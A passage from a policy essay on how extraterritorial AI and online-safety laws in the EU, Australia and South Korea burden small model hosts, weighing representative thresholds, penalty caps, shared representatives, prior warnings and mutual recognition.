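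If he is right about small developers, the people worried about withdrawal can also be right. A broadly written but weakly enforced law drives out hosts that take it seriously, such as lemmy.zip, and leaves those that don't. This is also bad for residents, who most need protection from the careless hosts.

### Protect residents or stop serving them

Regulators answer that nobody has a right to serve a country's residents while refusing to protect them. In September 2025, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company about three "nudify" services, which together received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. The company had advertised undressing "any girl" and offered options for "schoolgirl" images. It withdrew from Australia within about two months, and the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, cited the withdrawal as evidence that the country's codes were working.

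The regulator, eSafety, took the same position in 2026 in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. It had given one of those services, which had 50,000 visits a month, 14 days to introduce age checks. Some civil-society groups want strict rules for similar reasons. Park (2026) writes in *Challenges in Korea’s AI Framework Act* that South Korean groups led by the lawyers' association Minbyun campaigned for EU-style prohibitions to protect fundamental rights.

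This argument is strong for a nudify site, because almost nobody loses anything of value when it leaves, but weaker for a repository whose users are mostly doing something harmless. The argument also assumes that blocking access protects people. eSafety expects fewer Australian children to become victims but gives no figures from after the withdrawal.

Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, told it that Australians were using models from the site to create child abuse material. All account holders must now take steps to stop people misusing their models for such material or for pro-terror content. The wording suggests that the change applies worldwide, which would give an uploader in Ohio a duty that originated with an Australian regulator. Hugging Face must enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach, and it faces penalties of up to A$49.5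 million if it fails to comply with the Australian codes. A small repository could quickly adopt the same terms but would struggle to enforce them.

### Avoision

According to the AI Act's preamble, the rule on output is this broad because it is meant to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. Yew and colleagues call such manoeuvres "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. They classify avoision by which part of the Act a firm tries to escape.

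| Part of the Act | What a firm could do | What a small host could try |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Run the AI abroad and have a person there use its output to make decisions about Europeans | Move its server out of the EU |
| Exemptions | Present commercial work as research, or call a model open-source while withholding what others need to use it | Add a research-only notice to an ordinary release |
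| Categories | Sell a teaching tool as a general-purpose model, or stay just under a compute threshold | Split a large fine-tuning job into several small ones |

Relocation is probably the least useful of these proposals. In an Illinois case about biometric data, Google argued that its conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that the photographs came from Illinois residents and an Illinois internet address. Moving a server would help just as little under the AI Act. Moving the training may help more, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

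Redefining a product is more promising. A developer can train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and Slaughter and May notes that the Commission does not count the teacher's computing power towards the student's total. A capable model could therefore stay below the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission is stricter in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, where it assesses split systems as a whole, so dividing one into harmless-looking parts should not help.

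Yew and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples are hypotheses with little documented practice behind them, and that courts may rule some of them out. They also accept that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. Their definition does not cover a genuine geoblock, which keeps the service away from the people the law protects. Meta's Llama 4 terms come closer to meeting the definition because they still let the models reach European consumers.

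Most of these techniques require lawyers or engineers. A large company that dislikes a rule can redesign its service around it, while a volunteer is more likely to block users in that country. If legislators exempt volunteers, large companies can try to qualify for the exemption too, but removing it would subject volunteers to the rule again.

### South Korea's threshold for appointing a representative

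The hypothetical small host in the decision rule would comply only if compliance cost less than $700 a year. A legislator who brings the cost below that would keep the host available and make it comply. Exempting the host, or reducing the expected penalty until ignoring the rule is cheaper than blocking the country, would also keep it available, but without making it meet the rule's requirements.

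South Korea has tried an exemption based on size. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. But a foreign AI business with no address or office in Korea must appoint a local representative only if it meets at least one of four conditions, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American companies, sets out:

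- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million)
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
- a fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order from the science ministry

According to a critique published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this shields all but the largest technology companies. That is slightly exaggerated, because a company with $7 million in AI revenue is not especially large. But Civitai would probably have been shielded. Its worldwide sales in spring 2025 came to about $3.5 million a year, assuming as before that each buyer spent $10 a month, and given its traffic, it very likely had fewer than a million daily users in Korea.

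The threshold saves a small host little more than the cost of a representative. The American guide lists no similar size limit for the Act's duties to tell users about generative AI and label its output. The definition of an AI business, quoted by CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, includes individuals, but a hobbyist with Korean users could still argue that they are not running a business, as they could in Europe.

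In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (roughly, "What does a domestic representative do?"), the lawyer Yi Su-gyeong (2026) lists three tasks for the representative: submitting safety results for the most advanced systems, asking the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supporting the safety measures for systems that do. A small host, such as a repository of hobby models, would rarely need any of these.

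Size thresholds are risky because harm does not depend on size. The three nudify services that left Australia in 2025 together had about 3,300 Australian visits a day, a third of 1 percent of Korea's user threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, recommends that Korea drop the revenue and user thresholds and base oversight on what a system does. That would catch a dangerous small service, but every small host would have to work out its own risk category. Korea's fourth condition is a reasonable compromise, although it applies only after the ministry has found the host, sent it an order and fined it for disobeying, all without a representative to contact.

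Large companies have also been slow to comply. Only Anthropic had completed its registration by 7 August 2026, according to Lee Na-yeon's ZDNet Korea report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished registering. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won (about $13,000), and the government is generally deferring fines for at least the first year. A fine this low would not ruin a small host, but it also gives a company with a trillion won in revenue little reason to hurry.

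### Targeting tests and smaller penalties

A targeting test would exclude hosts that have foreign visitors but didn't seek them. The GDPR has one for goods and services, and the Commission's guidance on incidental use moves the AI Act slightly in that direction. The Locatefamily.com decision shows that such a test does little to reassure hosts if the regulator doesn't explain how the test applies. Legislators could list the facts that keep a host outside the rule, such as having no local advertising, currency or paid customers. Slaughter and May asks for "safe harbours" of this kind.

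A nudify site could meet every item on that list and still be popular in Australian schools. The Online Safety Act avoids this problem with its separate test for a material risk of significant harm. A targeting test with that exception would exempt Haiku's forum but not the nudify site, though the host of an unfiltered image generator might have trouble knowing whether it was exempt.

Another proposal is to cap penalties at a percentage of what a host earns in the country. The EU and British laws use percentages of worldwide revenue. If the hypothetical small host had local revenue of $2,000, a 10 percent cap would limit its fine to $200. With a one-in-ten chance of a penalty each year, it would expect to lose $20 a year by ignoring the rule. It would stay in the country but would have no financial reason to spend more than that on compliance.

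The cap would also be zero for a site with no local revenue, however harmful the site was. A sensible version would apply to late or missing paperwork and keep the ordinary maximum for hosts that knowingly allow serious harm. The AI Act's lower limits on fines for small companies help somewhat, but they don't apply to model providers, who are the most likely to release something for free.

### Sharing representatives and paperwork

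Hosts that do need a representative could share one. Firms such as DataRep already sell this service, and a government or charity could offer it free to low-risk hosts. The savings could be considerable because the requirements add up. South Korea alone has separate representative rules under its AI, privacy and e-commerce laws. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that large platforms must comply with the e-commerce rule by 21 January 2027.

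European law makes free representation difficult. A charity would be unwise to accept a representative's liability under the Digital Services Act, or its supervisory duties under the AI Act, for thousands of strangers. Acting only as a postal address would be easier but would protect nobody. Korea has had this problem with its privacy law. Lee Na-yeon reports that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had appointed law firms or separate companies as their representatives even though they had Korean subsidiaries. The privacy regulator told them to appoint the subsidiaries instead.

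Standard documentation would help more small hosts and save them more work. The Commission already supplies a template for training summaries, and Ofcom has a digital toolkit. A repository could go further by filling in the details it already holds, such as the base model, licence and file history, and asking the uploader for the rest. No law discussed by Slaughter and May or in the American guide to Korea's Act requires platforms to do this for uploaders.

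A draft of Korea's decree took a more useful approach to high-impact AI. According to CCIA, a business using another developer's system would count as compliant if the developer had already done the required work and the business had not significantly changed how the system functions. Other laws could apply the same rule to small hosts. The risk is that everyone would pass on the same compliance statement without checking it. Most compliance statements on Hugging Face are already only a paragraph long, and Cerqueira Da Costa doubts that regulators have the tools to verify what providers declare.

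### Warnings and mutual recognition

If regulators had to warn a host before penalizing it, the host could wait without risking an immediate penalty for misreading an unclear rule. Lobsters chose to wait. South Korea's AI Act requires this step for high-impact AI. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a business faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it disobeys a corrective order. The Act requires no such warning under its rules on representatives, and Yi notes that the fine there is the same for a first violation as for a third.

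The drawback of warnings is that a host can profit from breaking the rules until the letter arrives, then close and reopen under another name. Ofcom fined Fapello's operator partly to remove that kind of gain. Warnings therefore suit a missing risk assessment better than a site that makes fake nudes. They also do not guarantee that a service will stay. The British company that eSafety warned in 2025 left Australia instead of adding safeguards. That suited the regulator, but it would be a loss if the service were a code repository.

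CCIA proposed mutual recognition for Korea's disclosure rules. Its draft wording would let the ministry accept compliance with a foreign law that protects users to a comparable level. A host that had labelled its images for Europe would then not have to design another label for Korea. The ministry does not appear to have adopted the proposal, and the AI Act has no general equivalent for foreign providers. The GDPR's adequacy decisions also recognise foreign protections, but only to allow personal data to flow to approved countries. They do not exempt foreign companies from the GDPR.

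Regulators would have to agree on what counts as comparable, and companies would have reason to seek out the weakest law that qualified. Large companies would also benefit more than small ones, because they already comply with several sets of rules, while the Ohio developer may not comply with any. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for a foreign regulator to recognise, so the developer would first have to meet European or Korean standards in full, the same expense that makes blocking attractive now.
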